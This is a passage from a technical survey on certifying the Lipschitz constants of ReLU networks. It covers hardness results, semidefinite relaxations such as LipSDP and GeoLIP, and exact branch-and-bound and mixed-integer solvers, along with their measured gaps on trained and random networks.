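has one hidden layer with 2n neurons, because |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z). All its output weights are 1, so it is convex and its formal and true constants agree. Its ℓ2 constant is its largest output on the unit ball, which is also the greatest length of ±v_1 ± … ± v_n. If V is the matrix with columns v_i, this number is the ∞→2 norm of V, the greatest ℓ2 length of Vt over all vectors t with entries between −1 and 1. Any matrix can play the role of V, so a hardness result for this matrix norm applies to Lipschitz constants without any further construction.

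Briët and colleagues prove such a result as a warm-up to a more general problem about matrices. They show that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to approximate the largest value of Σ|v_i·x| over unit vectors x within a factor greater than √(2/π) + ε. The threshold √(2/π) is a fraction of the maximum, and its reciprocal, √(π/2), is exactly the factor that the relaxation guarantees. Khot and Naor had earlier obtained the same threshold under the Unique Games Conjecture, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

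Their proof uses a function that takes different values on concentrated and spread-out vectors. The function is the average of |±x_1 ± x_2 ± … ± x_m| over all 2^m choices of signs. If x has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, the average is 1. If all the entries are 1/√m, the signed sum is approximately a standard normal variable for large m, so the average is close to √(2/π), about 0.798.

The reduction starts from a labelling problem on a graph, in which the labels at the two ends of each edge must match according to given rules. Each vertex gets a block of inputs, one per label, and its own copy of the averaging function. Linear equations connect the blocks of neighbouring vertices. If some labelling satisfies all the edges, the network reaches its full height at an x with a single nonzero entry in each block. If every labelling violates most of the edges, the equations force x to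 spread out within most blocks, so the height stays close to 0.798 of the full value.

For ℓ∞ changes, the same network's Lipschitz constant is the ∞→1 norm of V, which is the quantity in Grothendieck's inequality. According to Briët and colleagues, Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proved in 2009 that approximating this norm within a factor below K_G is hard under the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns constraint problems in which the value of one variable determines the value of each variable it is paired with. Under the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which almost all constraints can hold together from instances in which almost none can. The survey *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011) calls the result unusual because it proves an algorithm optimal without determining the algorithm's exact approximation factor.

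The MAX-CUT reduction gave a limit of 17/16 for approximating the ℓ∞ constant, assuming only P ≠ NP. The ℓ2 result improves this to π/2, about 1.571. If V is a matrix from the hard ℓ2 instances, a new network whose weight vectors are the columns of VᵀV has an ℓ∞ constant equal to the largest value of (Vr)·(Vt) over sign vectors r and t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is the largest ‖Vt‖², the square of the original ℓ2 constant. Squaring the constant also squares its hardness factor, from √(π/2) to π/2.

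| Norm for input changes | Guaranteed factor for F, one hidden layer | NP-hard below | Hard below, assuming Unique Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 (exact) | – | – |
| ℓ2 | 1.253 | 1.253 | 1.253 |
| ℓ∞ | K_G, between 1.676 and 1.783 | 1.571 | K_G |

For norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ2, no constant-factor approximation seems possible. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Vijay Bhattiprolu and co-authors that the corresponding matrix norms are hard to approximate even within almost polynomial factors. The ℓ1 constant is again easy to compute because the ℓ1 unit ball has few corners.

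### LipSDP and its dual

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang used the ℓ∞ relaxation in 2018 to certify networks with one hidden layer, treating it as a heuristic for a hard quadratic problem. In 2022, Wang and colleagues showed that their own relaxation, implemented in the tool GeoLIP, always gives the same value and that Grothendieck's inequality limits its error.

LipSDP, published by Mahyar Fazlyab and co-authors in 2019, starts from changes instead of gradients. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δz_i be the resulting change in the number entering neuron i and Δy_i the change in its output. The slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, so Δy_i lies between 0 and Δz_i, and therefore

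Δy_i (Δz_i − Δy_i) ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 and the smallest number ζ such that

ζ‖Δx‖² − (Σ u_i Δy_i)² ≥ Σ λ_i Δy_i (Δz_i − Δy_i)

for all vectors Δx and Δy, including those that no ReLU could produce. Here the u_i are the output weights. For changes that do occur, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the output changes by at most √ζ‖Δx‖. The requirement is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalue. The entries of this matrix are linear in ζ and the λ_i, so a semidefinite solver can find the smallest ζ.

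For the triangle network, the multipliers λ_i = 3 and ζ = 9/4 suffice. Let Δy' be the vector Δy with its mean subtracted from every entry. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side then equals

3‖Δy' − ½Δz‖² + (9/4)‖Δx‖² − (3/4)‖Δz‖².

This is never negative, because ‖W_1‖ = √3 and so ‖Δz‖² ≤ 3‖Δx‖². LipSDP therefore certifies √(9/4) = 1.5, the same value as the relaxation with unit vectors.

Wang and colleagues explain this agreement by proving that, for ℓ2 changes and one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of their relaxation. The two problems have the same optimal value, which one approaches from above and the other from below. The factor √(π/2) therefore also holds for LipSDP, whose original derivation did not provide it.

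Fazlyab and his co-authors also proposed a tighter variant, LipSDP-Network, with additional multipliers for pairs of neurons. Patricia Pauli and colleagues later showed that its results need not be upper bounds. The variant assumes that

(Δy_i − Δy_j)(Δz_i − Δz_j) ≥ (Δy_i − Δy_j)²

for every pair. Suppose the numbers entering two neurons both rise by 1, while one neuron is active throughout and the other inactive. The left-hand side is then 0 and the right-hand side is 1. The version with one multiplier per neuron, LipSDP-Neuron, does not use this assumption and remains valid. A third version, LipSDP-Layer, saves time by using a single multiplier for a whole layer, but Kuang and colleagues note that rescaling the neurons can then loosen the bound, as it does with the product of norms. Separate multipliers prevent this, because each λ_i can compensate for the scale of its neuron.

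Wang and colleagues compared the programs on networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The table gives ℓ2 constants.

| Hidden neurons | Lower bound on F | GeoLIP and LipSDP | Product of norms | Time, GeoLIP | Time, LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.799 (exact) | 8.801 | 13.936 | 1.2 s | 15.7 s |
| 64 | 11.901 | 12.573 | 22.501 | 1.3 s | 64.2 s |
| 128 | 13.030 | 15.205 | 30.972 | 1.7 s | 216.1 s |
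| 256 | 14.610 | 18.590 | 35.716 | 4.1 s | 758.1 s |

The exact value comes from trying all the patterns, and the other lower bounds are the largest gradient norms at 200,000 random inputs. With 16 neurons, the semidefinite bound is only 0.02 per cent too high, much closer than the guarantee requires. With 256 neurons, it is 27 per cent above the sampled value, more than the 25.3 per cent the guarantee allows for F. The formal constant must therefore be at least 18.590/1.253 ≈ 14.83, which is above the sampled value. Either the samples missed the steepest region or the formal constant is larger than the true one.

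Both programs give the same bounds, but GeoLIP was about 185 times faster on the widest network, probably because its matrix is smaller. GeoLIP's matrix has 257 rows, one for each neuron plus one more, while LipSDP's also has a row for each of the 784 pixels.

### LiPopt and polynomial optimisation

The norm of a formal gradient can also be treated as the maximum of a polynomial in the neurons' slopes. LiPopt (Fabian Latorre, Paul Rolland and Volkan Cevher, 2020) bounds such polynomials for ℓ∞ changes with a sequence of increasingly large linear programs. Programs of higher degree give tighter bounds but take longer to solve, and the degree must be at least the number of weight layers.

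In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, LiPopt could handle only degree 2, and hence only one hidden layer. At degree 3, its projected running time was more than 200 hours for a network with eight hidden neurons. On a network with 256 neurons, LiPopt at degree 2 gave an upper bound of 1,011.65 in 2,690 seconds, while GeoLIP gave 425.04 in 70.9 seconds. The largest sampled gradient norm was 306.98.

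Wang and colleagues argue that general polynomial optimisation ignores the structure that makes a constant factor possible with one hidden layer. Maximum independent set is also a polynomial optimisation problem over a cube, and it has no constant-factor approximation unless P = NP. But polynomials can express conditions that the semidefinite programs above leave out, such as when each ReLU is active. Tong Chen and co-authors (2020) used these conditions to build semidefinite programs that estimate the true ℓ∞ constant instead of the formal one.

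### What depth does to the guarantee

LipSDP and GeoLIP extend to deeper networks by including the inequality for Δy_i and Δz_i at every hidden neuron. The bounds stay valid, but the proofs of the factors no longer apply. With two hidden layers, the formal gradient contains products of two slopes, and its ℓ1 norm becomes a maximum of terms with three signs each instead of two. Wang and colleagues note that no constant-factor algorithm exists so far for general problems of this kind, and leave open whether their relaxation has a guarantee that does not depend on the network.

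Connecting triangle networks in a tree shows that a factor as small as 1.253 is certainly lost. The outputs of three triangle networks, each with its own three inputs, become the inputs of a fourth. The first three can all have gradients of norm √2 at the same time, whatever positive values they output, and the fourth multiplies the norm by √2, so the true constant is 2.

LipSDP cannot certify a bound below 1.5² = 2.25 for this network. Its inequality still holds if we replace every number in Δx and Δy with a vector and every product with an inner product, because it holds in each coordinate. Any vectors that satisfy the ReLU conditions Δy_i·(Δz_i − Δy_i) ≥ 0 therefore give a lower bound on √ζ.

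1. In one triangle network, let the three inputs change by plane vectors of length 1/√3 that point 120 degrees apart. Their squared lengths add up to 1, and each Δz_i has length 1.
2. Let Δy_i = ½(Δz_i + r), where r is any unit vector. This satisfies the ReLU condition with equality.
3. The three Δz_i add up to zero, so the output changes by (3/2)r. Its length is 1.5, and we are free to choose its direction.

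The first three networks can thus produce exactly the 120-degree vectors that gain another factor of 1.5 in the fourth.

With k hidden layers of this kind, LipSDP's bound is 1.5^k and the true constant is (√2)^k, so their ratio grows by 6 per cent with each layer. With four layers, 81 inputs and 120 neurons, the ratio already exceeds the one-layer guarantee, since the bound of 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06 is 27 per cent above the true constant of 4. None of the papers gives this example. If we build the tree from one-layer networks on which the relaxation is nearly at its worst, the ratio of the bound to the formal constant grows by almost 25 per cent with each layer.

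The gap between the formal and the true constant can grow much faster. Kuang and colleagues argue that semidefinite bounds are unacceptably loose for general networks, because any method that ignores the biases may lose a factor proportional to the width at every layer. These losses can multiply when staircases are chained. Connecting three ten-ramp staircases in series gives a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Its true constant is 1, attained between x = 7 and x = 7.5, where all three staircases rise. Its formal constant is 10³ = 1,000, so no semidefinite bound based on the weights alone can be lower than that.

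Approximating the true Lipschitz constant within any finite factor is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no polynomial-time method can avoid every failure of this sort unless P = NP.

Trained networks are less extreme. Wang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ constants on MNIST networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Largest sampled norm | GeoLIP | Product of norms | Time, GeoLIP |
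|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 311.88 | 529.42 | 9,024 | 121 s |
| 6 | 1,168.8 | 5,156.5 | 14.2 million | 284 s |
| 7 | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | 82.4 million | 330 s |

GeoLIP's bound rises from 1.7 times the sampled norm with two hidden layers to 7.4 times with seven. Sampling underestimates the true constant, so the bound may be tighter than these ratios suggest. The product of norms is about 73,000 times the sampled norm on the deepest network.

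### Solving one layer at a time

Speed is the other obstacle for deep networks. Each iteration of an interior-point method, the usual solver for semidefinite programs, takes time at least cubic in the matrix dimension, according to *(DNN)^2*. LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and every neuron, so doubling the size of the network multiplies the work per iteration by about eight.

*ECLipsE* (2024) replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones, each about the size of a single weight matrix. For a network with 50 hidden layers of 100 neurons, LipSDP needs a matrix of dimension 5,000 or more, while ECLipsE solves 50 problems of dimension about 200. By the cubic rule, this is roughly 300 times less work per round of iterations.

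Kuang and colleagues explain how the pieces fit together. ECLipsE measures the change Δy at each layer with a matrix M, as the quantity ΔyᵀMΔy, and chooses the matrices so that this quantity never grows from one layer to the next. It starts with the identity matrix M_0 = I at the input. At hidden layer i it chooses a diagonal matrix Λ_i of multipliers and sets

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_(i−1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i.

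After the last hidden layer, the method finds the largest number c for which M_k − c wᵀw has no negative eigenvalue, where w is the row of output weights. The squared change in the output is then at most ‖Δx‖²/c, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/√c.

On the triangle network, we can set Λ_1 = λI. The matrix M_1 then has eigenvalue λ in the direction (1, 1, 1) and λ − ¾λ² in the other directions. The second eigenvalue must be positive, so λ must be below 4/3. In the direction of the output weights, c can be as large as λ/3, which approaches 4/9 as λ approaches 4/3. The bound is again 1.5.

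The matrices Λ_i that ECLipsE finds are also valid multipliers for LipSDP, so ECLipsE's bound is never lower than LipSDP's best. It may be higher, because ECLipsE fixes each Λ_i before it reaches the later layers and looks only one weight matrix ahead. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the loss in tightness as small in experiments and says that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth. The variant ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small semidefinite program with a closed formula, which is much faster but usually gives looser bounds.

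ECLipsE cannot avoid the losses on the tree of triangles or the chain of staircases, because it starts from the same inequalities as LipSDP. The local version by Xu and Sivaranjani can, on small enough balls, because it uses information about the biases. If the slope of a neuron stays between α and β throughout the ball, the inequality for that neuron becomes

(Δy_i − αΔz_i)(βΔz_i − Δy_i) ≥ 0.

When α = β, this forces Δy_i to equal αΔz_i, so nothing remains to relax. In the chain of three staircases, no neuron switches within 0.2 of the input x = 7.25, so the slopes there are known and the local bound can come down from 1,000 to the true slope of 1. Xu and Sivaranjani also prove that, under a mild condition on the slope ranges, the small program at each layer has a solution, so the algorithm never stops partway through the network without a bound.

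## Exact solvers and how loose the bounds prove to be

Polynomial-time bounds for general networks with two or more hidden layers have no guaranteed approximation factor, so we can only measure how loose they are on particular networks, by comparing them with the true Lipschitz constant. Exact solvers can compute this constant for networks with up to about a hundred neurons. They take exponential time in the worst case, but they produce valid upper bounds before they finish.

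### Backpropagation as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear function under linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. LipMIP, a solver by Jordan and Dimakis, encodes both the forward and backward passes of a ReLU network in this form, using three operators.

- The affine operator computes Wx + b.
- The conditional operator turns the number x entering a ReLU into a variable a, which is 1 if x is positive and 0 if x is negative.
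- The switch operator computes the product ax.

In the forward pass, the output of each ReLU is ax. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives from later layers by the same variables a. Since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z) and max(y, z) = y + σ(z − y), the three operators can also express the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of the gradient, but not the ℓ2 norm, which is not piecewise linear.

Linear inequalities can describe these operators if we know numbers l and u with l ≤ x ≤ u. For an undecided neuron, where l < 0 < u, the conditional operator becomes

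l(1 − a) ≤ x ≤ ua.

With a = 1, x has to lie between 0 and u, and with a = 0 it has to lie between l and 0. (The appendix by Jordan and Dimakis prints a different pair of inequalities, which would wrongly exclude inputs with x between −1 and 0.) The product y = ax becomes

x − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ x − l(1 − a) and la ≤ y ≤ ua.

When a = 1, the first pair forces y = x, and when a = 0, the second pair forces y = 0. At x = 0, the conditional operator allows a to be either 0 or 1, so LipMIP assumes a network in general position.

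LipMIP gets the bounds l and u from interval propagation. If u were too small, the program would exclude valid inputs and its maximum might be too low. Wide bounds are safe, but they usually make the solver slower.

For the network from the section on interval propagation, which computes the smaller of σ(x) and σ(y), the program gives a tighter bound than intervals do. On the box of radius 2 around (1, 3), the neuron σ(x) and one neuron of the second layer are undecided. With a and s as their variables, the gradient is (as, 1 − s). Intervals bound each entry by 1 and the ℓ1 norm by 2. In the program, both entries contain the same s, and the inequalities for the product give as ≤ s. The norm is therefore at most s + (1 − s) = 1, which is the true constant, even if a and s can take any values between 0 and 1.

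Letting the 0-or-1 variables take any value between 0 and 1 turns the program into a linear one, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP. This only adds possible solutions, so the maximum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the bound is not exact, the solver makes two copies of the program, sets one variable to 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and solves the linear version of each. It then splits the copies in the same way. The steepest gradient must belong to one of the copies, so the highest value among the unfinished copies and the patterns already found is a certified upper bound even if the solver stops early.

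Jordan and Dimakis measured how the average bound improves with time on random networks and on networks trained on synthetic data.

| When the solver stops | Bound, random | Time | Bound, trained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program only | 5.51 | 0.02 s | 2,088 | 0.03 s |
| Gap of at most 100% | 1.94 | 133 s | 742 | 15 s |
| Gap of at most 10% | 1.10 | 356 s | 485 | 51 s |
| Exact | 1.01 | 363 s | 446 | 60 s |

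Accepting a gap of 100 per cent cut the running time by 60 to 80 per cent, but accepting a gap of 10 per cent cut it by only 2 per cent on the random networks and 15 per cent on the trained ones.

### Splitting undecided neurons

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) uses a form of branch and bound that divides the input box instead of leaving the choice of splits to a general solver. The method works for every ℓp norm.

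1. Mark each neuron as on, off or undecided for the whole box, and bound the gradient norm with intervals.
2. Take the part of the box with the highest bound. Pick an undecided neuron from the earliest layer that has one. Every neuron in the layers before it has a fixed state, so this neuron switches along a flat hyperplane.
3. Cut the part in two along the hyperplane. In each half, use linear programs to find other neurons whose state is now fixed, and compute a new bound.
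4. If a half has no undecided neurons, it lies in a single linear region and its gradient norm is exact. Keep the largest such norm as a lower bound on the constant, and discard any part whose upper bound is no higher.
5. Stop when the highest remaining upper bound equals the lower bound.

On the same box as before, the method produces five parts.

| Part of the box | Undecided neurons | Bound on the ℓ1 norm |
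|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 2 | 2 |
| x < 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x > 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x > 0 and y > x | 0 | 1 |
| x > 0 and y < x | 0 | 1 |

Bhowmick and colleagues prove that a box with p linear regions needs at most 2p − 1 parts, counting the parts that are later cut. Every cut produces two nonempty halves, so p final parts require p − 1 cuts. In the example, three regions give five parts.

Each cut also fixes the state of at least one neuron. If q neurons are undecided at the start, there are at most 2^q final parts and 2^(q+1) − 1 parts in total. The work on each part takes polynomial time, so the running time can be exponential only in the number of undecided neurons. The limit is 2,047 parts for ten undecided neurons and more than two trillion for forty. With few inputs, the number of regions may be far below 2^q, and discarding parts reduces the work further.

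*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the method to all continuous piecewise linear activations. It also tests starting the search with a lower bound from five million sampled gradients. On one wine-quality network, this greatly reduced the number of stored parts but left the number of cuts unchanged. The method always cuts the part with the highest upper bound, and the part containing the steepest region always has an upper bound at least as high as the true constant. A part whose upper bound is below the true constant is therefore never cut, so discarding it saves only memory.

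Sampling could also greatly underestimate the Lipschitz constant. On a wider wine-quality network with 11 inputs, the largest of the five million sampled gradient norms was 1.63, while the true constant was 4.23. Splittgerber placed the points on a grid, and five million points in 11 dimensions allow only about four values per input.

LipBaB's linear programs have a small numerical tolerance, so the solver may occasionally accept an activation pattern that no input produces. Bhowmick and colleagues note that the reported constant could then be slightly too high. Such an overestimate is still safe to use in a certificate because it remains a valid upper bound.

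### The effect of the box size

A smaller box contains fewer of the points where neurons switch, so fewer neurons are undecided. Splittgerber measured this effect on the wider wine-quality network, which has two hidden layers of 24 neurons. Its activation function, MaxMin, sorts the neurons' values in pairs instead of setting negative values to zero.

| Range of each input | ℓ2 constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
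| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| Unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

Going from the smallest box to all inputs raises the Lipschitz constant by 27 per cent and multiplies the solving time by about 74. The time levels off because the box from −1 to 1 already contains most of what the solver has to search.

The smallest box may be enough for robustness certificates, because the Lipschitz constant only has to hold on a box around the image that contains the changes of interest. But even a small box can leave many neurons undecided in a wide network.

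### A formulation with quadratic constraints

*MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* allows products of variables in the constraints, so it does not need l and u to describe the operators. The unknowns are an input, the 0/1 variable of each neuron at that input, and a step of length at most 1. The program applies the linear map defined by the 0/1 variables to the step and maximises the length of the result. Since the squared ℓ2 length is quadratic, the program can handle ℓ2 as well as ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

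The formulation can also require each ReLU's input to be at least 2ε from zero, to avoid false gradients at switching points. With ε = 0, the program gives an upper bound. Any positive ε gives a lower bound, which equals the true constant once ε is small enough.

When the identity is written as σ(x) − σ(−x), the program returns 2 if ε = 0 and the true slope of 1 if ε is positive. But a large ε can exclude real regions. For example, σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1) has slope 1 between −1 and 1, and the program finds this slope only if ε is at most 1/2.

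In networks without biases, the size of ε does not matter, because scaling up an input moves it away from every switching point. The note reports no experiments, so it does not show whether quadratic constraints are faster in practice.

### The largest networks solved

The table lists some of the largest published computations. Layer sizes include the inputs and outputs.

| Solver | Layer sizes | Inputs covered | Norm | Time |
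|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 784-20-20-20-2 | ball of radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ | 69 s |
| LipMIP | 8-40-40-40-100 | ball of radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ | 98 s |
| LipBaB | 10-30-30-30-3 | box of side 0.1 | ℓ2 | 79 s |
| ExLipBaB | 13-20-16-8-3 | all | ℓ2 | 10.9 hours |
| ExLipBaB | 11-24-24-1 | all | ℓ2 | unfinished after 12 hours |

All five are ReLU networks. The largest has 120 hidden neurons, and its time covers comparing one class with the other 99. Times also vary widely between similar problems. For the first row, the standard deviation was 70 seconds, about as large as the average.

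The number of neurons alone does not predict the running time. ExLipBaB took 10.9 hours on a network with 44 hidden neurons and did not finish on one with 48. Both computations covered all inputs, so every neuron was undecided at the start. Splittgerber suspects that the dataset matters even more than network size, because training on harder data may divide the input space into more regions.

Stopping early helps here too. On LipBaB's largest network, the first interval bound was 139.8 after 0.2 seconds. The bound fell to 30.7 after 19 seconds and reached the exact value, 19.5, after 79 seconds. Splittgerber expects branch and bound to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless it uses their sparse structure.

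### Measured gaps

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of other methods for ℓ∞ changes. The MNIST networks are those in the first row of the previous table. The synthetic networks have layer sizes 10-20-30-20-2, and their domain is the whole unit cube. CLEVER is a statistical method that extrapolates from sampled gradient norms.

| Method | Error, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Error, synthetic |
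|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | 21 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | 0 | 69 s | 0 |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |
| LipSDP-Network | +114% | 21 s | +39% |
| Greedy SeqLip | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Product of norms | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

CLEVER underestimates the Lipschitz constant on one set of networks and overestimates it on the other, so its result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The local methods LipLP and Fast-Lip give the tightest upper bounds on the small MNIST balls, but are much looser than LipSDP on the whole cube, where more neurons are undecided.

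The last three rows reflect more than looseness, because these methods bound the global ℓ2 constant, while LipMIP computes a local ℓ∞ constant. To convert between the norms, Jordan and Dimakis multiply the bounds by √d, where d is the number of inputs. This is valid because a gradient's ℓ1 norm is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm, but the conversion is exact only if all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude.

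For ℓ1 changes, the constant depends on the largest entry of the gradient. This never exceeds the ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 bound doesn't need to be multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs, but Jordan and Dimakis appear to have applied that factor here too. They report that LipSDP is 16,147 per cent too high on an MNIST network, or about 162 times the true constant. Dividing by √784 = 28 reduces this to 5.8 times. On random networks with 16 inputs, dividing by √16 = 4 lowers LipSDP's error from 560 to 65 per cent. This is below Fast-Lip's 168 per cent, although the published table ranks Fast-Lip ahead.

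Splittgerber's February 2026 comparison avoids both problems because all of its values are global ℓ2 constants. The table covers the ReLU networks in his comparison for which the exact computation finished. The interval column gives the bound that ExLipBaB starts from.

| Dataset | Exact | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Network | Intervals | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 11.21 | – | 11.22 | 15.22 | 14.27 |
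| Wine quality | 1.74 | 1.84 | 1.30 | 4.78 | 5.86 |
| Bike sharing | 10,802 | did not converge | 5,895 | 20,846 | 30,848 |

For these networks, which have only two or three narrow hidden layers, the product of norms is between 1.3 and 3.4 times the true Lipschitz constant. This is weak evidence of how loose the bound is for deep networks.

Two LipSDP-Network values are below the exact constant. Splittgerber treats them as failures of convergence, but the invalid inequality that Pauli and colleagues found in this variant could also explain them. On the bike-sharing network, a certificate based on the LipSDP-Network value of 5,895 would give a radius 83 per cent larger than the true constant supports. Jordan and Dimakis also used LipSDP-Network and listed it as an upper bound. Their averages are above the exact values, but this does not show that the method always gives a valid bound.

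In a simpler test, Splittgerber trained 20 ReLU networks to reproduce |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The networks' average exact constant was 1.15, close to that of |x|, but LipSDP gave 1.62 and the product of layer norms gave 3.12.

### Training and regularisation

Exact values can also be used to tell whether a change in training affects the Lipschitz constant or only the bound. Jordan and Dimakis trained a network with layer sizes 2-20-40-20-2 on 256 synthetic points and ran LipMIP on the unit square every 25 epochs. The constant rose during training, and so did the absolute errors of the other methods.

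They then compared several forms of regularisation. Adversarial training kept the Lipschitz constant lowest. Penalising the squares of the weights led to a higher constant than no regularisation, although it might be expected to make a network flatter. The effect may not be general, because the penalties were weak enough to leave training accuracy unchanged and the experiment used one small dataset.

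In a separate experiment, wider networks had only slightly larger true constants, while the errors of the fast methods kept growing with width. Someone who looked only at the bounds could conclude that width makes networks much steeper. Depth had a much larger effect on the constants, so Jordan and Dimakis had to plot them on a logarithmic scale.

### Why HiQ-Lip gives an estimate

*HiQ-Lip* searches for the formal constant for ℓ∞ changes. With one hidden layer, it looks for signs r_j for the inputs and t_i for the neurons that maximise

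Σ A_ji r_j t_i,

where A_ji is the weight from input j to neuron i, multiplied by the neuron's output weight. The method treats inputs and neurons as the nodes of a graph. It merges nodes until the problem fits on a small quantum device, solves the small problem, and then undoes the merging step by step while improving the signs. Most of the published experiments simulate the device on an ordinary computer.

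The value HiQ-Lip finds is only a lower bound on the maximum, as with any search. An upper bound would require a completed branch-and-bound search or a set of valid semidefinite multipliers, and HiQ-Lip provides neither. In tests on real hardware, five runs on one problem returned the same solution, which shows that the device is consistent but not that the solution is optimal.

The sum also differs from the formal constant F because it allows each neuron a slope of −1 or 1, while the correct formula allows 0 or 1. The sum's maximum is at least F, because slopes between 0 and 1 also lie between −1 and 1, and at most 2F, because every vector of signs is the difference of two vectors of zeros and ones. For the triangle network, the maximum is 4 and F is 2. This may explain why some published estimates are above the formal constant.

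| Hidden neurons | Formal constant | HiQ-Lip | GeoLIP | Largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 112.04 | 127.96 | 121.86 | 112.04 |
| 16 | 176.76 | 186.09 | 186.05 | 176.74 |
| 128 | unknown | 329.33 | 338.20 | 272.94 |
| 256 | unknown | 448.89 | 449.60 | 333.99 |

On the two wider networks, HiQ-Lip's estimates are slightly below GeoLIP's certified bounds. The paper describes its method as heuristic but presents such values as tight upper bounds. The estimates may well be above F, but a search that stops short of the maximum could also return a value below F. The search could still help with certification. Converting its signs to slopes of 0 and 1 and computing the gradient norm for that pattern would give a proven lower bound on F, and GeoLIP would supply the upper bound.

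For deeper networks, HiQ-Lip multiplies the estimates for each layer and divides the product by a number that grows with depth. For a network with three hidden layers, one version of this divisor lowers the estimate from 3,246 to 1,093, close to GeoLIP's 923. But no fixed divisor of this kind can give a valid bound for every network. For example, if a network passes a single number through three ReLUs and all its weights are 1, its true Lipschitz constant is 1 and so is every factor in the product, but the printed formula divides by 16 and returns 1/16.

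## Random, trained and specially designed networks

The hardness proofs use networks whose weights encode graphs and formulas. Networks trained for practical tasks, such as recognising digits, are not built this way, so the proofs may not show how hard they are to certify. But practical networks are easy to certify only if fast methods find good bounds on them.

The hard networks remain hard when their weights change slightly. The network built from a graph with n vertices and m edges has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant equal to the square root of the maximum cut. Changing each first-layer weight by at most 1/(4nm) changes this constant by at most 1/(4√m). This is less than half the distance between √(k−1) and √k for any cut size k up to m, so we can still determine the maximum cut from the constant. Every network in this neighbourhood is therefore as hard as the original. But the neighbourhood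 shrinks as the graph grows, so the argument does not cover networks whose weights are all random.

### The typical constant of a random network

Random weights are a natural test because training starts from them. In *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) study ReLU networks with d inputs and L hidden layers of N neurons each. They draw all weights from normal distributions, with variance 2/N in the hidden layers and 1 in the output layer. With these variances, a layer without biases preserves the squared length of its input on average.

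With one hidden layer, we can estimate the gradient at a fixed input directly. About half of the N neurons are active, and each adds the product of its output weight and one input weight to a given entry of the gradient. These N/2 products have variance 2/N each, so the entry has variance 1. A gradient with d entries therefore has length about √d.

Geuchen and colleagues prove that a wide network is very unlikely to have another region that is far steeper, even though it has a huge number of regions. With high probability, the ℓ2 constant of a network with one hidden layer lies between √d/(4√2) and C√d, where C is a fixed number that does not depend on the width. Their upper bound for deeper networks grows exponentially with depth, but Dirksen and colleagues have since removed most of that growth. The table leaves out constant factors.

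| Random network | Lower bound, ℓ2 | Upper bound, ℓ2 | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, any biases | √d | √d | Geuchen and colleagues |
| L hidden layers, symmetric biases | √d | 4.2^L · √(d ln(eN/d)) | Geuchen and colleagues |
| L hidden layers, no biases | √(d ln(eL)) | √(d ln(eL)) | Dirksen and colleagues |
| L hidden layers, random biases | √(d ln(eL)) | √d · (√L + √ln N) | Dirksen and colleagues |

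The results for deep networks require wide layers. For the matching bounds in the third row, N must be at least of order dL⁶ ln(eL). Depth then has little effect, since going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies √ln(eL) by only about 2.4. The last row assumes that the biases come from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and no heavy tails, such as a normal distribution. It's unknown whether the √L in that row is necessary or an artefact of the proof.

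Dirksen and colleagues also cover the other norms, and their result for ℓ1 changes shows that sampling typical inputs can greatly underestimate the Lipschitz constant. At a fixed input, the d entries of the gradient behave roughly like independent standard normal variables, so the largest is about √(2 ln d), or 3.7 for d = 784. The ℓ1 constant is of order √d, which is 28 for the same d, because some regions have a gradient entry far larger than any at a typical input.

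### Fast bounds on the same networks

The product of the layers' norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant of wide random networks by much more than these theorems might suggest. The vector of N output weights has length about √N, and a first layer with many more neurons than inputs has norm about √2. With 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, the product is about 156, while the true constant is of order 10. Each additional hidden layer multiplies the product by about 2.8.

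Semidefinite bounds have the same problem with width, because the formal constant is itself of order √N. To see this, choose any unit vector x and activate exactly the neurons for which u_i(w_i·x) is positive, where u_i is the output weight and w_i the weight vector. In the direction x, the resulting formal gradient has slope

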